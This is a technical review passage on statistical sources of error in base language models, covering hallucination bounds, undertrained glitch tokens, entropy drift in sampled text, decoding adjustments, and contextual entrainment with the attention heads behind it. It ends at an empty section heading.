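Kalai and Vempala use the Good-Turing estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, that a model cannot work out from other information. They assume that the training data contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

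hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents, n. Miscalibration compares the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to groups of statements. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007.

The birthday corpus is too small for the formula, but it illustrates why the bound holds. About 20% of future statements will be about unseen people, so a calibrated model must give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all the possible ones are false, so almost every sample from this 20% will be false. A model could avoid this by only repeating statements from its training data. It would then give 100% of its probability to statements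 that should get only 80%, so its miscalibration would be at least 20 percentage points and the bound would allow a hallucination rate of zero.

This original bound is weak when there are few possible falsehoods. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing at a monofact rate of 20%. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a stronger result by using the model as a classifier. The classifier sees an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, and accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

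error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (true statements / false statements) − δ

where δ is the measure of miscalibration that they define at that same threshold. If 20% of the true statements are about unseen people and the classifier rejects them all, it gets 10% of the mixture wrong. Doubling this gives 20% again, and the next term is now only 1/364. They also extend the analysis to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know".

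Hallucinations of this kind result from calibration and are not a departure from it. The model correctly assigns some probability to facts it has not seen, but it doesn't know which facts those are, so some of its statements are false. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains, the model is calibrated about which token comes next, which implies nothing about whether a statement is true. These falsehoods are therefore not evidence of bad training or of an implicit objective.

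The argument doesn't explain all hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent the kinds of facts that usually appear several times in the training data. Titles of academic papers usually do appear several times, so invented references need another explanation, such as limited model capacity.

### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate below the monofact rate is consistent with the bound.

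They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some of the training records twice. Repeating about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Repeating all of them had no effect, because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

Miao and Kearns also trained existing neural networks on 10,000 invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of T5-Small's training, hallucinations fell by about 40% and accuracy on direct questions changed little. But the same late repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of modern base models. Early repetition reduced hallucinations in the GPT-2 models by 8 to 10%, but ordinary training followed it, so miscalibration may not have been the cause. The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination better than they support miscalibration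 as a general remedy. They also involved only small models and further training on artificial data, not pretraining.

### Tokens that training barely reached

Some tokens are so rare that a model learns almost nothing about them. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so a token can be in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in the training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins with the first systematic account of these "glitch tokens", in 2023. They found tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly when asked. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

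Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find undertrained tokens from a model's weights. The network represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding substantially only when the token appears, so the embeddings of unused tokens stay small or shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that had small embeddings or were similar to tokens known to be unused. They then gave the model repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely, and confirmed a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. In most models, they confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

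A comparison of two models supports their explanation. Pythia and an early OLMo model used the same tokenizer, but only Pythia was trained on the dataset used to build it. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 undertrained tokens in a 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model and 178 in an OLMo model of similar size. Changing the tokenizer can also help. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer suspected glitch tokens when the last 10% of the vocabulary contains multi-word tokens instead of more word fragments. Glitch tokens are still a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a way to repair them in finished models by changing how the text is split.

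Glitch tokens cause a fault that adds almost nothing to the training loss. If a token never appears in the corpus, the model is right to give it a probability near zero in ordinary text. The model fails when someone puts the token in a prompt, because it was never trained on a context containing that token.

### Falling back on overall frequency

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, the overall frequency of each token is a sensible starting point. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the more uncertain a 410-million-parameter Pythia model's predictions were, the closer they were to the overall token frequencies in the training data.

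Stolfo and colleagues also found individual neurons in the final layer that control this shift. The network gives each token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. These "token frequency neurons" raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This multiplies each token's probability by the token's frequency raised to some power a, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a is −0.1, a token that is 10,000 times rarer than another becomes 2.5 times more probable relative to it. They established the neurons' role by holding each one at its average activity and measuring how the predictions changed. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model.

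One neuron unexpectedly moved predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. This would be a departure from calibration, but the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from one neuron. If the bias were large, giving every token its own correction should have reduced the loss noticeably, but the loss barely fell when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this.

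Frequency may matter more in unusual prompts. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tests models on texts in which the numbers determine the right probabilities. Base models were less well calibrated when one number in the text was much more common than the other in a large web corpus. Instruction-tuned models showed the opposite pattern, so this effect of frequency does not simply persist through all later training.

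Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models use additional neurons to predict rare tokens. These neurons are scattered through the network instead of grouped in a separate module. Models therefore seem to devote some capacity to rare tokens, even though each one contributes little to the loss.

### Learning a word from a few examples

A model can misjudge a rare word's probability and still distinguish some correct uses of the word from incorrect ones. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests for this ability by swapping words between sentences. In its example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model passes if it gives the correct sentences higher probabilities than the swapped ones. Other versions of the test swap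 grammatical forms, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

One study tested eight model designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. Average accuracy was lower on the rarest words than on the most common ones, by 21 percentage points for the models trained on less data and 16 points for those trained on more. The gap was largest for word meaning (32 and 29 points) and smallest for grammatical agreement (13 and 8). Accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, even for words seen only once.

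How well a model handles a rare word also depends on how much other text it was trained on. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, even on rare words that had appeared equally often in both corpora. They had presumably learned more about the surrounding language, which made each example more useful. The designs also differed more on rare words. In the test of meaning, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common. This suggests that a model's handling of the tail depends heavily on its design, which favours capacity and training as the explanation. But the models were small, several were not ordinary next-token predictors, and the test measures only which sentence a model rates as more probable, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

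Giving a model direct access to examples might help it predict rare tokens. A nearest-neighbour language model stores the network's internal state at every position in a body of text, together with the token that came next. To make a prediction, it finds the stored states most similar to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into the network's prediction. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-2 XL and a store of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia. On a test set chosen to include many rare tokens, the store reduced the average loss from 2.85 to 2.75 nats per token.

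The gain came from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the memory gave the correct token a lower probability than GPT-2 XL did alone, so using it made those predictions worse. When the correct token was rare, the retrieved neighbours usually did not include it. The stored examples of rare tokens were few and far apart, with examples of other tokens mixed in among them. Compressing the store also distorted the examples of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

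## Why sampled text becomes less predictable as it grows

Rare tokens add almost nothing to a model's training loss because they come up so seldom. They can have a much larger effect when the model is writing, because every sampled token becomes part of the context for all later tokens. Text that base models write by plain sampling, at temperature 1 and without truncation, grows steadily less predictable and sometimes ends in gibberish, while human writing stays about equally predictable throughout.

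### Entropy calibration

The standard measure of this drift is the gap between a model's entropy, H, and its log loss on human text, L. Let p̂ be the model's probabilities and X a prompt.

H = average of −log p̂(Ŷ | X), over texts Ŷ that the model writes

L = average of −log p̂(Y | X), over texts Y that people wrote

The calibration error is H − L, which is zero for an entropy-calibrated model. H and L are both sums over tokens, so one can also compare them at a single step t. Suppose a model's log loss is 2.5 nats at every position in human articles, but its entropy at the 500th token of its own articles is 3 nats. By that token, its writing has become less predictable than human writing, even though it sampled every token from its own probabilities.

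Cao and colleagues derive this measure from ordinary calibration by comparing a model's expected loss with its actual loss. The measure averages over all prompts, so opposite errors can cancel. For example, a model that wrote endless loops half the time and gibberish the other half could appear calibrated.

### How small errors add up

A model trains on human text but continues its own text when sampling. This matters only if the two differ in a way that affects prediction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines drift as the distance between the generated text and a reference text. If the distance counts only exact matches, the first different token is a permanent error, but a paraphrase adds no drift if the distance depends on meaning. Sampling is supposed to produce varied texts, so a different word is harmless unless it leads to a context that the model handles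 badly.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out how large the effect could be. If the model's distribution diverges from the true one by an average of ε per token, the total divergence over t tokens is εt. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of probability that the two distributions place differently is then at most √(εt/2). With ε = 0.01 nats, this limit is 50% after 50 tokens and 100% after 200, at which point the inequality no longer guarantees any resemblance between the model's texts and human ones.

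Cao and colleagues summarise the consequence for entropy, leaving out constant factors. At step t, entropy can differ from log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.01 at the 100th and 3.21 at the 1,024th. The original bound is looser. For the average gap over a text of T tokens with a vocabulary of M, it is

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε) / T)

For 1,024 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49 nats. A uniform distribution over all 50,000 tokens has an entropy of only 10.8 nats, so the bound rules nothing out. Even with ε = 0.0001, it allows a gap of 4.9 nats.

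Braverman and colleagues use an example to show that such large gaps are possible. Their hypothetical model writes perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random words. If T is 1,000, the model's log loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per token above the minimum, but 63% of its thousand-token texts end in random words.

They also found large gaps in the leading models of 2019, measured in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss or entropy. It can be read as the number of equally likely next words that would be just as hard to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on *New York Times* articles but 61.2 on its own writing after 700 tokens, a rise from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. An LSTM trained on a small news corpus went from 58.3 to 93.1, and another transformer (the type of network that GPT-2 uses) went from 28.1 to 34.7. Entropy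 was close to log loss at the start of a generation, and the gap widened as the text grew.

### Nineteen newer models

Cao and colleagues tested whether larger and newer models still drift. They used 19 base models from the Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion) families. The texts were Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts from WritingPrompts, and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem where there was one, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. For each model and dataset, they averaged the entropy at each step over 5,000 continuations and compared it with the log loss on 5,000 human texts.

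Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the texts went on. Entropy rose over the course of the models' own generations and ended well above log loss. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on the two prose datasets, but more slowly in the larger models on code.

In Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations, excerpts with entropy below 1 nat per token included a long list of storm names and a passage that seems to be copied from an article about an episode of *The Office*. Excerpts at about 2.5 nats were mostly fluent, with some muddled facts. Those at about 5 nats were incoherent, and one at 7.6 nats was a jumble of characters and fragments of code. Excerpts with intermediate entropy also scored best in an automatic comparison with human text. So although entropy rises on average, a minority of texts become too predictable.

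### A toy model of derailment

To explain the slow improvement with size, Cao and colleagues propose a toy model of how a text goes wrong. The model is trained on m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by sampling from those tokens. If it emits a singleton, a token that appeared exactly once in training, the text derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with C more nats of entropy.

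If q is the chance of emitting a singleton at each step, and H₀ is the normal entropy, the expected entropy at step t is approximately

H₀ + q × t × C

If q is 1 in 10,000 and C is 4 nats, the excess is about 0.04 nats at the 100th token and 0.4 nats at the 1,000th. The excess at each step grows in proportion to t, so the total over a text grows roughly with the square of its length.

More data helps only by lowering q, which equals the share of the training sample made up of singletons. For a very large vocabulary and sample, q is proportional to

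m^(1/α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the tail gets heavier and extra data reduces q less. Ten times as much data cuts q by more than half when α is 1.5 (an exponent of −1/3), but by only 19% when α is 1.1 (an exponent of −0.09).

The toy model predicts how fast calibration error falls with scale on each dataset. Cao and colleagues measured α from word frequencies, then fitted the actual exponents using models of different sizes.

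| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means calibration error is proportional to m^(−0.10). To divide the error by 10, m must grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.10), or ten billion. At −0.13 the factor is about 50 million, and at −0.33 it is roughly a thousand. If these trends continue, scale alone will not fix the drift in prose.

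The predictions get the order right, with code improving faster than prose in every family, but they are a weak test of the mechanism because there are only three datasets and code differs from prose in many ways besides its tail. The derivation also holds only when α is above 1, so it does not cover WikiText, where the formula predicts that error should grow slightly with scale. Finally, the predictions concern the amount of training data, but the fits use the number of parameters, which is a fair substitute only if developers trained larger models on proportionally more text.

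Cao and colleagues also did not trace individual rises in entropy back to rare tokens. Real models are not counting single words, so the explanation also depends on concepts and phrases having similarly heavy tails. Cao and colleagues suggest that the newer model families improve faster because midtraining used cleaner and less varied text, but most developers have not published enough detail to check this.

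Errors can also accumulate without a lasting rise in entropy. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied false claims in long answers, mostly from post-trained models. In one test, the estimated rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to roughly 28% for the largest. Larger models therefore deteriorated faster in relative terms (153% against 14%) but remained more accurate. The models' entropy jumped at the first false claim and fell by half within one token, so it gave little sign of the errors that followed.

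### The price of truncation

If rare tokens cause the drift, a decoding rule that avoids them should stop it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled from Llama and other models with top-p at 0.9. They measured entropy as a "branching factor", the effective number of choices per token. In base models, it usually fell as the text grew, whereas it rises without truncation. Their prompts differed from those of Cao and colleagues, so truncation may not be the only reason for the contrast. Still, dropping up to a tenth of the probability at each token can matter when measuring how entropy changes over a long text.

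Yang and colleagues also replaced the start of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, as it would in the toy model, but then generally fell as the model continued the text. This suggests that derailed text can recover, at least with truncation, which never happens in the toy model.

People sometimes write unlikely words. Top-k and top-p truncation give a probability of zero to every token they remove, so log loss becomes infinite if a person used one of those tokens. Lowering the temperature compensates for drift later in the text but also makes the next-token probabilities less accurate, though the effect is milder than that of truncation. Suppose the four possible next tokens have true probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and a model predicts them exactly. Its entropy and log loss are both 1.14 nats. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities become about 55%,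 29%, 12% and 3%. Entropy falls to 1.05 nats, but log loss rises to 1.15.

Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. They treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write. Every reduction in temperature lowered entropy and raised log loss. Models of different sizes needed about the same temperature for entropy to match log loss, which may explain why people still truncate the output of large models about as much as that of small ones.

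Instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions and suitable replies, had a similar effect in Qwen2.5. It lowered entropy and raised log loss, especially in larger models. The largest ended up with too little entropy, which fits the loss of variety that other researchers report after post-training. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning appeared to increase calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect they misconfigured its tokenizer, so this result is hard to interpret. The general pattern explains how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though the base models they are built from drift.

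### Lowering entropy without raising log loss

The trade-off is not a mathematical necessity. Braverman and colleagues showed that a different adjustment avoids it. Ordinary temperature sharpens the distribution at each token separately. Their adjustment sharpens the distribution over whole texts, giving each text a new probability proportional to

p̂(text)^(1 + α)

Here α is a setting of the adjustment and no longer describes a power law. At α = 0, the slope of the log loss is L − H, the log loss minus the entropy. If entropy is above log loss, the slope is negative, so increasing α a little lowers the loss. At the value of α that minimises the loss, entropy and log loss are equal. The adjustment therefore both calibrates the model and improves its predictions of human text. But rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 requires summing over every possible text. With a vocabulary of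 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4812 possible texts of 1,024 tokens.

Sharpening whole texts differs from sharpening tokens because it takes account of where each token leads. Cao and colleagues use this to derive an approximation that works one token at a time. It makes the new probability of each candidate token proportional to

p̂(token)^(1 + α) × e^(−α × F)

where F is the future entropy, the total entropy of the rest of the text if that token comes next. Suppose two candidates each have a probability of 10%, but one leads to continuations with 250 nats of entropy and the other to continuations with 260. With α at 0.1, the second becomes only 37% as likely as the first. Truncation would treat the two alike. The adjustment can also spare an unusual word that leads to an ordinary continuation.

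They prove that an algorithm can make this adjustment without raising log loss. It works backwards from the last token. At each step, it chooses the α that minimises log loss on human text, then trains predictors of future entropy using sampled continuations. With this α, replacing the human token at that step with one from the model barely changes the expected total loss. Doing this at every position turns a human text into a generated one, so entropy and log loss must be nearly equal. If the predictors are wrong by at most δ nats on average, entropy and log loss differ by at most about 2δ nats per token, plus a term for any inaccuracy in choosing α.

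The proof assumes that a learning algorithm can predict future entropy accurately on new text in a reasonable amount of time. Cao and colleagues find this plausible but did not test it. The procedure also requires far too much computation, because it needs a separate predictor for each pair of position and candidate token, or about 51 million for a 1,024-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem shows that text can in principle be both coherent and diverse, given good enough predictions of future entropy.

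Looking only a short way ahead is more practical. Braverman and colleagues adjusted an LSTM using only the entropy of the following token, and its perplexity on long generations fell by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, look several tokens ahead but compute the entropy for only a few candidates. Their method beat top-k, top-p and a related rule on creative writing and summarisation, as judged by another language model. They also prove that the best setting does not raise log loss. Their calibration guarantee is narrower than Cao and colleagues' because it covers the entropy of the next few tokens after a human text, not the drift over a long generated text.

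### Which predictions are at fault

It is tempting to conclude that base models predict human text well and fail only on their own. One can test this directly when the right probabilities are known for every context. *DistillLens* (2026) does so for small "student" models trained to imitate a larger "teacher", with a measure that it credits to Arora and colleagues. It first finds the student's average error per token, ε(l), on text of length l that the teacher wrote. It then finds the total error R(l) on text that the student wrote, and computes

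excess error = (R(l) − l × ε(l)) / (l × ε(l))

If the student's error is 0.01 nats per token on the teacher's text, the expected total over 100 tokens would be 1 nat. If the total on the student's own text were 1.5 nats, the extra 50% would be due to the unfamiliar contexts.

Nobody can apply this measure to human language, because we have no record of how people would continue a passage that no person would have written. High entropy after such a passage may not even be a mistake. Garbled text on the web is probably followed by more garbled text, so a model that spreads its probability over many possible words after a few nonsensical ones may be making a reasonable inference from its training data.

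Even so, the drift must begin with errors on human text. A model that predicted perfectly in every context people might produce would write texts with the same distribution as human ones, so its entropy would equal its log loss. The result about sharpening whole texts implies the same, since any gap between entropy and log loss means that some adjustment would improve predictions of human text. That adjustment is hard to learn because it depends on how the rest of a long passage will turn out. The errors can also be tiny, as in the model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words. Training therefore tends to leave such errors behind, and sampling magnifies them by taking the model into contexts for which it has had little training.

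Better training might therefore remove the drift without changing the objective. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, in recurrent networks such as LSTMs, minimising next-token loss can make continuations of a given length statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The slow improvement on prose suggests that current base models are far from achieving this.

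The direction of the drift is also evidence about whether base models have an implicit objective. A model biased toward text it can easily predict would tend to have an entropy below its log loss. Under plain sampling, base models on average have an entropy above their log loss, which counts against a general bias toward predictable text. They could still have a weaker bias that other errors outweigh, or one that operates only in some contexts.

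## The pull of words that stand out in the context

Base models often favour words that stand out in the text they are continuing or in their training data. This is a salience effect when it gives a token more probability than the text warrants. But prominent words are often likely too. A story that has mentioned a lighthouse will probably mention it again, so a model should give "lighthouse" more probability after the first mention, and it errs only if the increase is too large.

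A word can stand out because it has already appeared in the text, because it is common in the training data, or because of the prompt's layout and wording, such as when it comes first in a list of options. Researchers have studied the first of these causes most closely.

### Words that have already appeared

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave models simple questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", either alone or after a short context. A related context contained a similar fact, that bananas are white on the inside. An irrelevant context contained the fact that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. A random context was a single arbitrary word, such as "Promotion". They measured how much each context raised the probability that the model would answer with the word from that context ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion"). They tested four base models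 (GPT-2 XL and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters) and one instruction-tuned Llama model.

All three contexts raised the probability of their word in all five models. The word usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply this by 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues call the effect contextual entrainment. Because even random words produce it, they argue that it occurs regardless of meaning, although meaning affects its size. A false statement, such as the claim that bananas are green on the inside, had a stronger effect than a true one.

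Context can also help a model predict a correct answer. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When the same prompt followed a sentence about the main language of Russia, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the experiment on base models of different sizes. They report changes in logits, the scores behind a model's probabilities. If a context raises the wrong word's logit by x more than the correct answer's, it multiplies the wrong word's probability relative to the correct answer by eˣ. Converted in this way, their averages for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models are:

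| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | × 665 | × 2.9 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | × 302 | × 1.7 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | × 19 | × 85 |
| Random: "Telescope." | × 2.1 | × 8.8 |

Larger models resisted false and related statements better but responded more strongly to irrelevant and random words. The boost to the wrong word followed the same trends in Pythia models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they have learned. A random word would not be filtered out because it doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. They did not examine the models' internals to check this.

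An irrelevant token in the context changes larger models' predictions more, but these models are also much surer of the correct answer to begin with. After a random word, the smallest Cerebras-GPT model still rated the correct answer about 250 times as probable as the random word, and the largest rated it about 3,800 times as probable. The paper's description of larger models as worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens is therefore true only of how much the context changes their predictions.

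Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences. They put a sentence c before a question q and measured how much this raised the probability of the model repeating c as its response. For a sentence of n tokens, the average change per token is

E = (1/n) × Σᵢ [log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)]

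The average was 2.11 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, 2.42 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. A value of 2.11 makes each token about 8 times as probable, and a six-token sentence about 300,000 times as probable. However, the measure combines two effects. The model can favour a single word without any cue, or it can copy the rest of a sentence after repeating the first few words, which is easier.

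Instruction tuning left these scores almost unchanged (2.14 for Llama) but made the models' answers less sensitive to the context. When the context was a true statement about something else, the Llama base model's accuracy fell from 79% to 45%, while the tuned version's fell from 79% to 73%. With a false statement, the base model's accuracy fell to 22% and the tuned version's to 55%. The difference may be partly due to format, since a base model can continue a statement and a question in many ways besides answering.

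Liu and Chu found that the pull of true sentences was slightly weaker in larger models, while that of false ones was slightly stronger. The table instead shows a sharp fall for false statements, but the two experiments measured different things. One measured the probability of a single false word in the answer, and the other measured the probability of repeating a whole false sentence after a question.

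### Heads that copy and heads that suppress copying

The best-understood copying mechanism in language models involves attention heads, the parts of a network that look back at earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current position. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each name is a single token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how two heads in different layers work together to predict "Lovelace":

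1. At the first "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer looks back one token and records that the previous token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer looks for a token with that record, finds "Lovelace" and raises its probability.

The later head is called an induction head. The mechanism needs two layers because "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" share no information until the earlier head adds the record. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that the mechanism also works on sequences the model has never seen, because it uses patterns in the context instead of patterns memorised in training.

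*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) summarises the original evidence. In small models, induction heads appeared during training at about the time the models got better at using long contexts, and removing the heads made the models worse at this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial sequences. Switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

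Induction heads don't fully explain contextual entrainment. They need a cue, such as the second "Ada", but "Promotion" becomes more probable after "They are" even though it did not follow those words before. Niu and colleagues therefore searched for other heads, using an algorithm that learned which of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads to switch off to reduce entrainment, with a penalty for each head removed. For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. A distracting context normally raised the wrong capital's average rank among the model's predictions from about 1,757th to 38th. Switching off the 36 heads kept the wrong capital at about 1,290th despite the context, and lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation by at most about 3%.

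The algorithm selected a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each type of question. Liu and Chu looked for heads that appeared in many of these sets. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, cut the average sentence-level effect from 2.02 to 1.11 in six base and instruction-tuned models. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. The effect therefore depends on particular heads, but this doesn't show that what they normally do is a mistake.

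Some attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head near the end of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions on web text, and it lowers the loss.

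Copy suppression shows that a model can learn to correct excessive copying, so strong copying heads alone are not evidence that its final predictions copy too much. Copy suppression also makes experiments that switch heads off harder to interpret. If nothing predicts "love", the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so removing a copying head can change the prediction less than the head's own contribution would suggest.

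### Is the pull an error?

Human writing repeats itself. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, counted repeated strings in Margaret Pedler's novel *The Hermit of Far End*. Some strings nearly 60 characters long occurred more than once, whereas in a shuffled version of the text, repetition fell sharply with length. Tanaka-Ishii also found that GPT-generated texts reuse material differently from novels, but those texts came from post-trained models, so they are weak evidence about how base models predict text.

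Human predictions are a poor standard for how strongly a model should expect repetition. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared the word predictions of 100 people with those of a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned on similar stories, using passages of 40 to 100 words repeated up to three times. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy fell from 0.87 on the first reading to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The model became almost perfect after one reading, while people improved gradually. The model was right to expect the passage to repeat, and people fell behind because they couldn't remember it.

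A base model's expectation of repeated words should be judged against how often words recur in its corpus. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured this recurrence in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, divided into windows of 1,024 tokens. They found that the more times a word has already appeared in a window, the more likely it is to come next. They infer that models learn to expect repetition because it improves their predictions of the training text.

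That explanation is plausible, but the measurement pools all words, so common words could produce the same trend. Suppose every word in a text is drawn independently, with "the" at 5% and "sonnet" at 0.001%. A word that has already appeared ten times is almost certainly a common one like "the", while a word that has not appeared is probably a rare one like "sonnet". The chance of recurrence therefore rises with the number of earlier appearances, even though no appearance affects what comes later. A better measurement would compare how often the same word comes next in passages that have already used it and in passages that have not.

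Even the rise after a random word could be reasonable. On a web page, a single word before a question might be a heading, and headings often name things that come up again. Suppose a model raises the word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. This raises the loss by about 0.001 nats when another word comes next and lowers it by 4.6 nats when that word does. The higher probability therefore reduces the average loss if the word comes next more than about once in 4,650 such cases. The size of the increase alone is not enough to tell whether the word comes next that often.

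To test for an excess, one could take new text and pick out every word that has already appeared in its passage. At each position, one would record the probability that the model gives these words, and then calculate

R = (sum of these probabilities) / (number of times these words came next)

If the probabilities add up to 1,200 and the words come next 1,000 times, R is 1.2, so the model overestimates recurrence by 20%. The test should calculate R separately for rare and common words, and for different numbers of earlier appearances, so that opposite errors do not cancel. Niu and colleagues, Kukreja and colleagues, and Liu and Chu compare each model's predictions with and without a context. Yan and colleagues show the same trend in models and the corpus, but do not compare its size in each on the same text. These studies therefore show that words in the context pull on a model's predictions,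 but not that the pull is stronger than it would be in a calibrated model.

The theory of local loss optimality suggests that, on ordinary text, models should give little excess probability to words already in the passage as a whole. Suppose these words make up 50% of next tokens and a model gives them 55% of the probability. Scaling down all their probabilities would correct this and reduce the loss by 0.005 nats per token, about 0.2% of the largest Pythia model's loss on recent web pages. That is a noticeable gain from a simple adjustment, and copy suppression shows that networks can learn such adjustments. An excess is more likely for particular groups of words, or in prompts unlike most of the training text.

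The same pull can help or hurt in such prompts. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B examples of multiple-choice questions with the content of the questions and options hidden. The model still learned to reply with A, B, C or D, because it copied the format. When they repeatedly showed it the answer "True" in a test of whether sentences were positive, it also answered "True" for a sentence about falling revenue. Repetition can also reinforce itself when a model continues its own text.

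### Frequency, position and wording

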